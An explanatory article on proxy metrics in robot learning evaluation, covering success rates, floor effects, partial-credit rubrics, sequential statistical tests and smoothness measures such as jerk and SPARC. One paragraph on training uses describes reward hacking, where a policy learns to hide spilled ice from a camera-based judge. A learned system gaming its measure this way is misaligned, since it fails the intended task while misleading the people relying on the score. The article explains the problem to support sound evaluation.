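# Proxy metrics in robot learning evaluation

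## What a proxy metric is and when a robot evaluation needs one

A proxy metric is a quantity that an evaluator measures in place of the outcome they care about, because it costs less to measure, responds to smaller differences or is easier to observe. In robot learning, which builds robot controllers by training them on data, the intended outcome is usually that the robot can do some job, such as folding a shirt or driving across town without hitting anything. Measuring this directly means setting up a physical robot, letting it try the job many times and having a person judge each attempt. Evaluators often instead count completed steps, score the smoothness of the motion, run the robot's software in a simulator, compare its outputs with recordings of human operators, or have another model judge a video. Any of these measures can improve without the robot getting better at the job.

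### Policies, rollouts and success

A robot evaluation tests a policy, which is a learned program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot actions. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) describes behaviour cloning, a form of learning from demonstrations, as the most common way to make one. A person steers the robot through the task hundreds or thousands of times, usually by remote control, while software records the camera images and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the policy until its commands come close to the person's on the same images. This procedure doesn't check whether the policy can complete the task, such as folding a shirt, so someone has to run the policy to find out.

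A rollout is one attempt by a policy at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or timeout. The success rate is the share of rollouts that meet the stated success criterion. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) call it the field's dominant metric and complain that papers often report it without the number of rollouts, the starting conditions or the success criterion.

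Without a written success criterion, evaluators can disagree about whether a rollout succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a case in which three of them watched a robot pour the ice from a cup into a sink. The robot then hesitated, moved the cup about above the table for a few seconds, set it down and tipped it over. Two of them counted the rollout as a failure and the third as a success, because they disagreed about what the task required. The group recommends writing the criterion down beforehand in enough detail to settle such cases: the robot picks up the cup, pours all the ice cubes into the sink and puts the cup back on the table without tipping it over. They also recommend that someone other than the criterion's author apply it, since a second person is more likely to find gaps in the wording.

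Even a carefully chosen success criterion can fail to capture the intended outcome. In a blog post on its simulation benchmark RoboLab, NVIDIA describes a policy told to put all the plastic bottles away in a bin. The policy put every bottle in the bin, along with an orange, which counts as a success under the literal wording of the task. Success rate is therefore itself a proxy for the intended outcome, though a better one than the proxies that studies check against it.

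A policy's success rate also depends on the conditions under which it is tested. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy from four starting arrangements, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, they ran it again from the same four arrangements, and it failed in all eight rollouts.

### Why very hard and very easy tasks are uninformative

Physical evaluations usually have only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). How much an evaluator can learn from so few trials depends heavily on how hard the task is for the policies being tested. When nearly every policy fails, the success rate cannot distinguish between them. This loss of information is called a floor effect. In the extreme case Snyder and colleagues give, a policy that gets through 90% of a task and a policy that never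 moves both have a success rate of 0%. A ceiling effect is the same loss when nearly every policy succeeds. NVIDIA's post raises this problem about benchmarks on which every system's reported score is over 90%.

The size of the loss follows from a simple model, which psychologists devised for exams. Give each policy a skill θ and each task a difficulty *b*, both on one scale, and let the probability of success be a logistic function of the gap between them:

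*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

In the Rasch model, a policy whose skill equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits this model to the passes and failures of AI agents. On the agent–task pairs that had results, the fitted scores ranked a success above a failure about 94% of the time. The model may well fit robots less closely, because it gives each policy a single number for skill, and a policy can be good at grasping but poor at pouring. It is still good enough to show how a task's difficulty affects how much its results reveal about a policy's skill.

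A rollout reveals more about θ when *p* changes faster with θ and when a single pass/fail result is less noisy. The variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*), and for the logistic curve so is the slope of *p* with respect to θ. Fisher information measures how much a result reveals as the squared slope divided by the variance, which here is also *p*(1 − *p*). *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) multiplies this quantity by a factor for how sharply each task separates strong from weak systems, and uses the result to pick the next task on which to test an AI agent.

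| Success probability | Information in one rollout | Rollouts that match 50 rollouts at 50% | Success probability after a one-unit gain in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | about 640 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.09 | about 140 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50 | 73% |
| 95% | 0.05 | about 260 | 98% |

A rollout at 2% success carries about a thirteenth of the information of a rollout at 50%, because the same improvement in skill changes the success rate much less. An improvement that takes a policy from 50% to 73% on a medium task takes it from 2% to 5% on a very hard one. Sampling noise also shrinks, but not by as much. The standard deviation of one pass/fail result falls from 0.5 at 50% success to 0.14 at 2%, a factor of 3.6, while the effect of a small improvement in skill on the success rate falls by a factor of about 13.

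An estimated success rate near 0% or 100% is off by fewer percentage points, which helps an evaluator who only wants the success probability. Near 100%, however, the failures are what matter, and their rate can remain uncertain even after a perfect score. A policy with a true failure rate of *f* has a (1 − *f*)^50 chance of completing 50 rollouts out of 50, and that chance drops to 5% only when *f* reaches 5.8%. So after 50 straight successes, the evaluator still cannot exclude a true failure rate of almost 6% at 95% confidence. A robot with that rate, handling a thousand parcels a day, would fail on about 58 of them. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 rollouts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

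### Change the task, run more rollouts, or change the measure

When success rates are near 0% or 100%, an evaluator can first try changing how hard the task is. The Toyota team compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task, and designed its experiments for success rates around 50% to make differences between the methods as clear as possible. The success rate is easy to shift, since widening the range of starting positions lowers it and adding demonstrations for the task raises it. The team also avoided testing disturbances that would make a policy fail from most starting positions.

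The Toyota team report that they often missed their target success rate, ending up well above or below it. It is hard to predict how a policy will do before running it, and no single difficulty suits a weak policy and a strong one equally. Adjusting the difficulty can also change what the evaluation measures. Testing whether a robot can pick up an apple, for example, doesn't directly measure whether it can slice one. And a success rate that the experimenter has tuned towards 50% means little on its own, so the Toyota team treat the relative rates as their most important results.

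The next option is to keep the task and run more rollouts, but precision improves slowly. In NVIDIA's post, the 95% confidence interval for a policy that succeeds in 90% of its rollouts is 80.5% to 95.9% with 70 rollouts, and 88.0% to 91.8% with 1,030. Comparing two policies is harder because both success rates are uncertain. In a pancake-flipping task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues counted 15 successes in 18 rollouts (83%) for one policy and 11 in 17 (65%) for another. Despite that gap, they estimate an 11% probability that the second policy is better. By the standard formula, an evaluator needs around 385 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 60%.

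Each rollout takes robot time and, usually, a person to put the objects back. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one rollout took roughly a minute, including the time the operator needed to set the scene for the next. The tasks were simple table-top ones, and that is quick by the field's standards. The study covered three tasks, three table heights, three camera positions and 121 object positions. Running every combination once would take 3,267 rollouts, or about 54 hours.

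Evaluators can use rollouts more efficiently than this. Snyder and colleagues devised a statistical test that lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence suffices, and report that it needs up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests with a sample size fixed in advance. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot-operating agents built on the language model GPT-6, repeats only the tasks whose scores vary most. It runs 23 of its 42 tasks on four layouts each and the other 19 on one, for 111 rollouts in total. The resulting average varied less than it did with three runs of every task, which takes 126. These methods help, but they do not make 50 rollouts as informative as 3,000, and many laboratories cannot run enough rollouts even for an ordinary comparison. The Toyota team ran 50 physical rollouts per task, policy and condition, more than most, and still warn that they could miss small effects. They see a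 significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise.

What remains is to change the measure, and this is where proxies come in.

### Three kinds of proxy

Some proxies score the same rollouts in more detail. A person still watches the robot do the task, but records more than a pass or a fail. For a long task, the evaluator can record milestones, which are intermediate steps marked as reached or not reached, and partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for the share of milestones (or of a rubric's points) that the rollout earned. For tasks that every policy completes, the evaluator can record the speed or smoothness of the motion. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes several measures of this kind: the share of sub-tasks completed, the length of the path that the robot's hand travels, the smoothness of that path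 and the time to completion. A finer score takes little extra work because the rollout is already being run, and it can distinguish policies that have the same success rate. However, the added detail may measure something other than the ability to complete the task, as when a policy reaches smoothly for the right object but drops it every time.

Other proxies replace the rollouts themselves with something easier to run, such as a simulator. Yang and colleagues hope that realistic simulation can stand in for extensive physical experiments, and Snyder and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy, because simulated physics and images differ from the real thing. Simulation still allows closed-loop evaluation, in which the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. A small early mistake can therefore put the robot in a position its training never covered, and the evaluator can see what happens.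 Open-loop evaluation cannot show this, because it tests the policy on recorded data, where its outputs do not change what it sees next. The usual open-loop measure is held-out action error, the average difference between the actions a policy predicts and the actions a demonstrator took, on demonstrations kept out of training. It needs no robot or simulator and runs in minutes.

The last kind of proxy replaces the human scorer with an automated judge, a model that uses images or video of the robot's real rollouts to decide whether it completed the task or how far it got. Near misses are hard for such a judge to score. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), a proposal without results yet, would build a judge from the policy's own image-processing part. Its planned test set includes three kinds of near miss that a judge would wrongly pass if it could detect only a rough resemblance to success: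 objects lying beside the container, objects the robot still holds above it, and the wrong object in the right place.

Evaluators can combine these. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replaces both the robot rollouts and the human scorer. A video model takes the first camera image and a policy's sequence of actions and predicts, as a video, what would have followed. The language model GPT-5 then classifies the video as a success or failure. An error in the result could come from either model.

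### How to check a proxy

The only way to find out whether a proxy predicts the intended outcome is to measure both on the same policies and compare the results. Most studies summarise the comparison as a correlation.

Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each policy's proxy score is plotted against its real success rate. It is the covariance of the two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Spearman's rank correlation, rho, has the same range and shows how closely the two measures agree on the order of the policies. It is Pearson's correlation calculated from the policies' ranks on each measure instead of their scores.

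Pearson's correlation and rank correlation can disagree badly. Imagine five policies with real success rates of 10%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 90%, and a proxy that gives them 12%, 52%, 50%, 48% and 88%. One very bad and one very good policy are enough to bring Pearson's correlation to 0.99, even though the proxy reverses the order of the middle three and the rank correlation is only 0.6. A constant offset affects neither correlation, so a simulator in which every policy scores 20 points higher than in reality would get a perfect 1 on both. For that reason, Yang and colleagues also want evaluators to report the difference between simulated and real success rates.

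The generated-video evaluation in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* correlated strongly with physical results (*r* = 0.983). The comparison used a decent amount of robot time, with the same 90 sessions for each policy, but it included only six policies. With so few points, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to nearly 1. Testing whether the pattern holds would require more policies, because more sessions per policy would only make the individual points more accurate.

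Which policies go into the check matters as much as how many. Those six came from a public leaderboard of general-purpose robot policies. A high correlation across such a group is evidence that the proxy can tell different kinds of policy apart. But developers more often have to choose between two versions of one policy, saved a day apart in training or trained with slightly different settings. The two versions' real success rates may differ by three percentage points, and a proxy that easily separates good designs from bad ones could be useless for choosing between them.

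Conversely, a proxy can track success within each policy design but mislead when designs are compared. Suppose one design moves smoothly because of how it generates actions, and another is always a little jerky. Within each design, the smoother versions might also succeed more often, so smoothness would look like a good proxy to anyone who tested one design at a time. But when the two designs are compared, the smooth one could score better on smoothness while succeeding less often. Showing that a proxy agrees with success within one kind of policy therefore doesn't establish that it agrees across kinds, or vice versa.

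Noise in the physical trials also limits what any such check can show. With 50 rollouts at a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the trials will often misrank two policies whose true success rates differ by five points. The check would then penalize a proxy that ranked them correctly.

### What the evaluator does with the number

How accurate a proxy has to be depends on its use. An engineer debugging a policy can use a crude one. If a judge flags 40 rollouts as probable failures and ten are fine, the engineer has wasted only a few minutes watching video. Shortlisting requires a better proxy, because the best candidate has to make the shortlist, but errors in the order of the shortlisted candidates do no harm if physical trials follow. For ranking, the proxy must also correctly order candidates that perform similarly. The reduced test set in *JustRUA*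 needs roughly this level of accuracy, because the paper offers it for comparing designs under fixed conditions and rules it out as a substitute for the full evaluation.

Public claims are even harder to support with a proxy metric. If a company announces a 95% success rate based on a proxy with a constant offset, the announcement is false, even though the same offset wouldn't change a ranking. A buyer who has never seen the robot fail would also have trouble noticing the error.

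Training is the most demanding use of a proxy, because the policy changes in response to the measure. If a judge passes every rollout in which the cup hides the spilled ice from the camera, a policy trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to hide the ice. Scoring well on the training measure while failing the intended outcome is called reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A proxy's accuracy on policies that were not trained against it is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on policies that were. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* proposes using its judge's scores as the training signal and measuring task success separately to test for improvement.

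## Partial credit when robots rarely finish the task

In 2025 Toyota Research Institute tested robots on household and workshop jobs that they rarely finished, and ran into the floor effect. In its study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the team examined whether a policy learns a new task better after training on many others. It pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from more than 500 of its own tasks and from public robot data. It then fine-tuned the policy, continuing its training on demonstrations of one new task. For comparison, it trained a single-task baseline from scratch on the same demonstrations.

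### Five long tasks and a list of milestones

The team designed five long physical tasks for a two-armed robot, none of which appeared in the pretraining data. To set a breakfast table, the robot slides open a cabinet door, puts a bowl, two cups, a plate, fruit, toast and a spoon on a tray, and pours cereal into the bowl. To install a bike rotor (the disc that the brake grips), it holds the wheel with one arm, seats the rotor and a lockring on it, and tightens the ring with a tool. To slice an apple, which can take three minutes, it cores and halves the apple, cuts at least one half into three or more slices, then wipes the knife, sheathes it and puts it away. The other two tasks were clearing a kitchen counter and cleaning a litter box. The team also built five long tasks in simulation, using containers, fruit and vegetables.

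In the physical trials, an operator ran every policy once for each starting arrangement of the objects, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. Between rollouts, the operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera view to an image of the intended scene. In simulation, the team ran 200 rollouts per task, policy and condition, compared with 50 in the physical trials (a few cases had slightly fewer than 200 because some files went missing). The simulated tasks also had a shifted condition, with lighting, camera positions and surface textures that differed from those in training.

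The Toyota team expected these long tasks to fall short of its 50% target for success rates, so it also measured partial credit, which it calls task completion:

*partial credit = milestones reached / milestones listed*

The list has 12 milestones for the breakfast table, 13 for the rotor and 14 for the apple. A robot that reaches nine of the 12 breakfast milestones scores 0.75. In the physical trials, the operator answered a yes/no question for each milestone, such as whether the robot put the toast on the plate. In simulation, software checked the positions of the objects. The team averaged each policy's scores over all its rollouts.

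### What partial credit changed

On the five physical tasks, the fine-tuned policy and the baseline differed significantly (at 95% confidence) in success rate on two tasks and in partial credit on four. In simulation, their success rates differed significantly on three of five tasks under ordinary conditions and on one under shifted conditions, while their partial credit differed significantly on four under both. Every significant difference in success rate favoured the fine-tuned policy, and partial credit favoured it on four of the five tasks in each setting.

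Only the fine-tuned policy ever completed the breakfast task. On the rotor and apple tasks, it completed part of the job in every rollout, while the baseline sometimes completed none of it. A policy fine-tuned on only 15% of the 229 breakfast demonstrations (about 34) still earned significantly more partial credit than the baseline trained on all 229.

One of the study's main findings depends on partial credit alone. The team varied the amount of pretraining data: a quarter of Toyota's own tasks, half of them, all of them, or all of them plus the public data. It then tested the policies on the five long simulated tasks, with 1,000 rollouts per data point. Success rates were too low to separate the policies, so the team reported only partial credit. With 15% of the fine-tuning data, all four pretrained policies and the baseline were statistically distinguishable, and the score rose with each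 increase in pretraining. This is good evidence that policies with more pretraining get further into a long task, but weaker evidence that they finish it more often.

Partial credit is more sensitive than success rate because it also counts the steps completed before a failure. Suppose a task has 12 equally hard steps and a rollout ends at the first failed step. A policy that passes each step 60% of the time finishes the task in 0.2% of rollouts, and one that passes each step 70% of the time finishes in 1.4%. By the usual approximation, an evaluator comparing success rates needs about 910 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first policy completes 1.5 steps on average and the second 2.3, and an evaluator comparing these averages needs only about 130 rollouts of each for the same chance.

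The advantage of partial credit is smaller when the policies are better. If two policies pass each step 80% and 85% of the time, the evaluator needs about 270 rollouts to compare them by success rate and 180 by partial credit. The advantage also depends on where the improvement occurs. If the better policy differs only at step 12, the gain in success rate is 12 times the gain in partial credit, so success rate is the better metric.

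### The pancake rubric

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a rubric of this kind for every task. Their pancake task shows why, through a third policy, C, that they tested alongside the two already described. The robot picks up a spatula in each hand, flips the pancake with one, then lifts it with the other and places it on a plate. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts, with equal weight for five milestones: the two spatula pickups, the flip, the lift and the placement on the plate.

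| Milestone | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up both spatulas | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Picked up the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Succeeded (pancake on the plate) | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |
| Partial credit | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Policy C flipped the pancake in every rollout, although its success rate of 17% makes it look nearly worthless. It had trouble picking the pancake up afterwards and managed this in only five rollouts. In four of those, the pancake reached the plate. An engineer can tell from these counts which part of the task needs more demonstrations.

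The 0.68 is much less helpful because it makes policy C look about two-thirds competent, when the policy fails to serve the pancake five times out of six. The individual milestones are informative here, but averaging them loses most of the information.

### Whose milestones, and how much each should count

The formula gives every milestone equal weight, but few tasks divide into equally important steps. On Toyota's breakfast list, putting a banana on the tray earns as much as pouring cereal into a bowl. One of the simulated tasks is to turn a large container upside down, and three of its six milestones are tilting the container past 45, 90 and 135 degrees, so half the credit is for stages of a single movement.

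How finely the evaluator divides a step also changes the score, even when the robots behave exactly the same. If the two spatulas count as one milestone instead of two, policy C's partial credit falls from 0.68 to 0.60, while policy A's falls only from 0.93 to 0.92.

An evaluator could weight the milestones by importance or difficulty, but this adds more choices to argue about. Checking whether the weights matter is more useful. If one policy reaches every milestone at least as often as another, no choice of weights can rank it lower. Policy A passes this test against both of the others. Policy B doesn't pass it against policy C, because B failed one flip, but C would rank above B only if the flip counted more than 16 times as much as each of the last two steps. Readers can check this if the evaluator publishes the count for each milestone.

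The choice of milestones is harder to correct afterwards. The Toyota team acknowledges that whoever designed a simulated task had a particular way of doing it in mind, which heavily influenced the milestones. The container task has separate milestones for touching the container with the right hand and with the left, so a policy that did the task with one hand would lose credit. This could bias a comparison between a policy that closely copies the demonstrators and one that does the task differently.

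Evaluators can reduce this problem by defining milestones by the state of objects, such as "the container is upside down", instead of the robot's movements. As with the success criterion, they can also write the list in advance so that nobody can choose milestones that favour a preferred policy. The list will still omit some steps and most kinds of harm. For example, Policy B hit something in two of its 17 pancake rollouts. The pancake rubric records collisions, but an average over completed steps does not include them.

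### When partial credit picks the wrong policy

The most serious objection is that success on the early steps may be a poor predictor of success on the last one. In the pancake counts, for example, if the rubric had stopped at the flip, policy C would have scored 1.00 and policy B 0.98, although B serves the pancake almost four times as often. A developer whose policy can't yet finish a task is in a similar position, because the policy's scores come mostly from the early steps.

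The two measures can disagree even when the rubric covers the whole task. Imagine two policies for the breakfast table, with 50 rollouts each:

- The first policy completes the task five times. In the other 45 rollouts it reaches ten of the 12 milestones, but never pours the cereal or places the spoon.
- The second policy completes the task 25 times. In the other 25 rollouts it can't get the cabinet door open, and it reaches no milestones at all.

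The first policy's partial credit is (5 × 1 + 45 × 10/12) / 50 = 0.85, and its success rate is 0.10. The second policy scores 0.50 on both measures. The first policy therefore ranks well ahead on partial credit, even though the second sets five times as many tables.

Average partial credit only loosely constrains the success rate. Suppose a rollout succeeds only if it reaches all *K* milestones. Then each failure scores at most 1 − 1/*K*, so a policy with success rate *p* has average partial credit *m* of at most 1 − (1 − *p*)/*K*. Successful rollouts score 1 and failures can't score below 0, so *m* is also at least *p*. With 12 milestones, an average of 0.85 is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 85%. The average guarantees at least one success only when it exceeds 11/12, or about 0.92.

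Which policy is better depends on what the evaluator wants to do. Someone choosing a robot to use tomorrow should take the second. A developer might reasonably prefer to keep working on the first if pouring cereal looks easier to fix than whatever goes wrong with the door. Partial credit doesn't settle that either, since the number of missed milestones doesn't show how hard they are to fix.

The obvious remedy is to report the success rate next to the average, as the Toyota team does for its main comparisons. The team also plots the whole distribution of scores for each long task, because very different behaviour can produce the same average. In the breakfast example, the plot would show one policy with nearly all its rollouts at 0.83 and another split evenly between 0 and 1. In April 2026, Toyota released the data files for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous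 Manipulation*. They list the score of every rollout, so anyone can redraw these plots. Each score is the fraction of milestones reached, but the files don't record which ones, so a reader can't reweight the milestones or see at which step a policy got stuck.

### How reliably people score a rubric

A rubric also requires more judgement from the scorer. It is fairly easy to see whether the apple ended up in slices, but the scorer must also judge whether the robot aligned the corer with the apple's centre. To find out how often scorers disagree, the Toyota team had a separate group check about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical rollouts. The second group disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases, and with the answers to rubric questions in 6.25%. The team also compared each recorded success with the one implied by the rubric answers, and corrected five rollouts before calculating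 its results.

At 6.25% per question, a 12-question rubric would produce an average of 0.75 disputed answers per rollout. Each answer moves the rollout's score by only a twelfth, and errors in opposite directions cancel when the evaluator averages over 50 rollouts. Blind scoring also helps, because an operator who doesn't know which policy is running can't favour one of them. These error rates are small compared with a difference like the one between pancake policies A and C, but they could matter for policies a few points apart. Agreement between two scorers is not evidence that the rubric contains the right questions.

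### Testing a difference in partial credit

Partial credit needs different statistical tests from success rates. For a pass/fail result, the success probability also determines the variance. Partial credit on a 12-milestone task can take 13 values, and its average doesn't determine its variance. A policy that always reaches exactly half the milestones and a policy that reaches all of them half the time and none otherwise both average 0.5, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

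For success rates, the Toyota team used a test that guarantees at most a 5% chance of a false positive, which here means claiming that two equally good policies differ. That test doesn't apply to partial credit, so the team used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its standard error. The t-test assumes normally distributed data, and scores in steps of a twelfth are not normal, so the 5% limit is only approximate. The team argues that the error is small with about 50 rollouts or more, because averages of many scores are close to normal. That argument is reasonable for 50 rollouts but not for ten. If a policy happened to stop at the same step in all ten, the estimated variation in its scores would be zero.

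The early-stopping test from Snyder and colleagues, called N-SCORE, does not have this weakness. It works for any score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator can check the result after every pair of rollouts. The evaluator starts with an evidence total of 1, runs the new policy and the old one once each, and multiplies the total by

*1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)*

where *r₁* is the new policy's score, *r₀* is the old policy's score and *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1. The total rises when the new policy scores higher and falls when it scores lower. Once it reaches 20, the evaluator concludes that the new policy has the higher average.

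The procedure is like betting repeatedly on the new policy and staking a share *ξ* of the money each time. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and a gambler who starts with one pound has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 pounds, whatever the distribution of the scores. The stake can change between pairs, but the evaluator must set it before seeing the result. N-SCORE uses the earlier scores to choose the stake that should make the total grow fastest. If the new policy scored 0.25 higher in every pair and the stake stayed at 0.5, the total would pass 20 pounds after 26 pairs.

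Snyder and colleagues reanalysed Toyota's long tasks with this method and compared it with STEP, the most efficient sequential test they know for pass/fail results. The table shows how many rollouts of each policy each test needed to find the fine-tuned policy better than the baseline. The maximum per policy was 50 physical rollouts or 200 simulated ones.

| Task | Partial credit (N-SCORE) | Success or failure (STEP) |
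|---|---|---|
| Breakfast table | 12 | 15 |
| Kitchen counter | 16 | 23 |
| Apple slicing | 29 | no decision |
| Litter box | 36 | no decision |
| Bike rotor | no decision | no decision |
| Simulated: cover fruit with a plate | 10 | 40 |
| Simulated: separate fruit and vegetables | 18 | 77 |
| Simulated: stack containers on a plate | 33 | 169 |
| Simulated: tip out vegetables | 38 | 154 |
| Simulated: turn a container over | no decision | no decision |

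The physical results match Toyota's original counts of two tasks and four. In simulation, however, STEP separated the policies on four tasks using success rates alone, where Toyota's analysis had found three, so some of the apparent advantage of partial credit came from the choice of statistical test. N-SCORE still needed at most about a quarter as many rollouts as STEP on each of those four tasks.

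Snyder and colleagues may have used a coarser version of the scores in their reanalysis, since they describe six to eight possible partial-credit outcomes per task, fewer than Toyota's longer lists would produce. On the physical tasks, an older test for bounded scores used slightly fewer rollouts than N-SCORE, 260 in total against 286, though N-SCORE was about 15% faster on artificial data with continuous scores. The 5% limit also depends on the assumption that the rollouts are independent and come from the same conditions throughout, which a change in the laboratory's lighting could violate.

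The limit applies only to claims about average scores. For the two imaginary breakfast policies, N-SCORE would soon correctly show that the first has the higher average, but that policy would still leave nine out of ten tables unfinished.

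## Motion quality and speed when success rates are tied

Partial credit separates policies that fail at different points in a task, but it gives every successful rollout the same score. When two policies succeed about equally often, an evaluator can also compare how the robot moved and how long the task took.

### RoboEval's 13 other measures

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such measures provide information that success rate does not. The team built eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including packing a box, lifting a tray, turning a valve and passing an object from one arm to the other. People demonstrated the tasks more than 3,000 times through a virtual-reality system, and the team trained six policies on the demonstrations. Two, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned one task at a time. The other four started from larger pretrained models: GR00T N1.6,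 X-VLA and two versions of π0.5, a general-purpose policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

Besides success rate, the team recorded 13 measures:

- task progress, which is a form of partial credit
- the length of the rollout, in seconds and in control steps
- the distance the hands moved, how far they rotated and how far the joints turned
- the jerk of the hands and of the joints
- collisions with the surroundings, collisions between parts of the robot, and slips, in which the gripper loses an object it was holding
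- the differences in speed and height between the two arms

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Wang and colleagues estimate it from four successive positions *x* of the hand, recorded Δt apart, and average the result over the rollout:

*jerk = |x(t+3) − 3x(t+2) + 3x(t+1) − x(t)| / Δt³*

On the box-packing task, π0.5 and ACT had overlapping success rates. The figures below include failed rollouts for the policies but only successful demonstrations for the humans.

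| Pack Box | π0.5 | ACT | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.54 ± 0.14 | 0.48 ± 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Task progress | 0.55 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Hand jerk (m/s³) | 27.6 | 6.8 | 28.2 |
| Hand path (m) | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Control steps | 567 | 614 | 130 |
| Slips per rollout | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Collisions with surroundings | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

ACT's hands moved with a quarter of the jerk of π0.5's, and their path was 2.7 times shorter. The differences in slips, collisions and task progress are within the margin of error. Jerk and path length therefore show a real difference that success rate misses, but it may not be a difference in skill. On jerk, π0.5 scores the same as the human demonstrators and ACT scores four times better, although people packed the box in less than a quarter of the steps. Over all tasks, the policies had lower hand jerk than people in 26 of 48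 comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way learned policies generate actions, which smooths the motion, while people steering a robot make many small corrections. Path length seems more sensible when policies are compared with people, because people took shorter paths than every policy on all eight tasks.

The most successful policy on each task led on 34 of the 104 other comparisons (33%). This count does not justify Wang and colleagues' conclusion that success is a poor proxy for overall quality. With six policies, the most successful one would lead on a measure unrelated to success about 17% of the time, so 33% is about twice the chance level. The measures also overlap heavily; for example, the two kinds of jerk have a rank correlation of 0.96. ACT had the lowest jerk of both kinds on every task but the highest success rate on only one, which accounts for 14 of the 70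 comparisons on which the most successful policy did not lead.

Some of the other losses were to policies that did almost nothing useful. On the handover task, GR00T had no slips, the best result of the six, but it also had no successes and a task progress of 1%. It presumably dropped nothing because it hardly ever held anything. A robot that never moved would have perfect scores for jerk, path length, collisions and slips.

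### Smoothness as a goal and as a sign of skill

Smoothness can matter in itself. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend measuring it mainly because the way a robot moves may affect whether people nearby accept it. The force on a carried object is proportional to its acceleration, so high jerk means the force changes abruptly, which may matter for fragile loads. But an evaluator can measure damage to the load directly, for example by counting broken eggs. Jerk is more useful as a proxy for wear on the robot's gears, which might take months to show up, although RoboEval's simulated trials provide no evidence about how well it predicts wear.

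How a robot executes its motion can also determine whether it succeeds. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual software that turns a policy's commands into joint movements with a controller that plans a smooth path within the robot's speed and force limits, so that fast commands don't make the arm lag or trigger a safety stop. With the new controller, a policy trained on the original demonstrations folded a towel in 97% of trials, up from 13%. The controller changes more than smoothness, so the whole gain can't be attributed to lower jerk.

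Jerk is also a flawed sign of skill because a robot can lower it by moving slowly. If the robot follows the same path at half the speed, its jerk falls to an eighth, because jerk scales with the cube of speed. Moon and colleagues allow for this by comparing policies at the same speed-up. At 2.4 times the original speed, their policy had 52% less jerk than one sped up uniformly, and it succeeded more often.

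Spectral arc length, or SPARC, is a smoothness score that largely avoids the speed problem. The evaluator breaks the hand's speed over time into its component frequencies, as one would with a sound, and measures the length of the resulting curve:

*SPARC = −∫₀^ωc √((1/ωc)² + (dV̂/dω)²) dω*

V̂(ω) is the strength of frequency ω divided by the strength at frequency zero, and ωc is a cutoff of at most 10 Hz. One smooth reach produces a curve that falls once. Pauses and repeated movements add bumps, which lengthen the curve and make the score more negative. The best score in practice is about −1.4.

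Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated SPARC for robots pushing a bowl of fake fruit across a table, using only the motion before the hand touched the bowl. One policy's scores ranged from −2.72 to −11.13, and the rollouts at both extremes succeeded. In the smoother rollout (−2.72), the robot reached the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds. In the other, its hand moved back and forth above the bowl before making contact, and the task took 15 seconds. The hesitation was visible in the SPARC score, but also in the completion time.

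*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on whether SPARC tracks success across policies, because it reports both on 120 simulated table-top tasks. NVIDIA's leaderboard for the benchmark lists 21 policies, and the rank correlation between their SPARC scores and success rates is 0.81. Part of that correlation may arise because failing robots often wander until the time limit, which lowers their scores. In one unusual pair from the paper, GR00T N1.6 moved more smoothly than π0.5 (SPARC −6.87 against −8.34) but succeeded in 7.2% of rollouts, against 28.0%.

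Among the ten policies with success rates between 33% and 50%, the correlation is only 0.42, which could easily arise by chance with so few policies. Two policies tied for sixth place, with success rates of 42.9% and 42.3%, have SPARC scores of −5.37 and −7.20. On this benchmark, smoothness can therefore separate good policies from very bad ones, as success rate already does, but it is doubtful that it can reliably show which of two similar policies is more capable.

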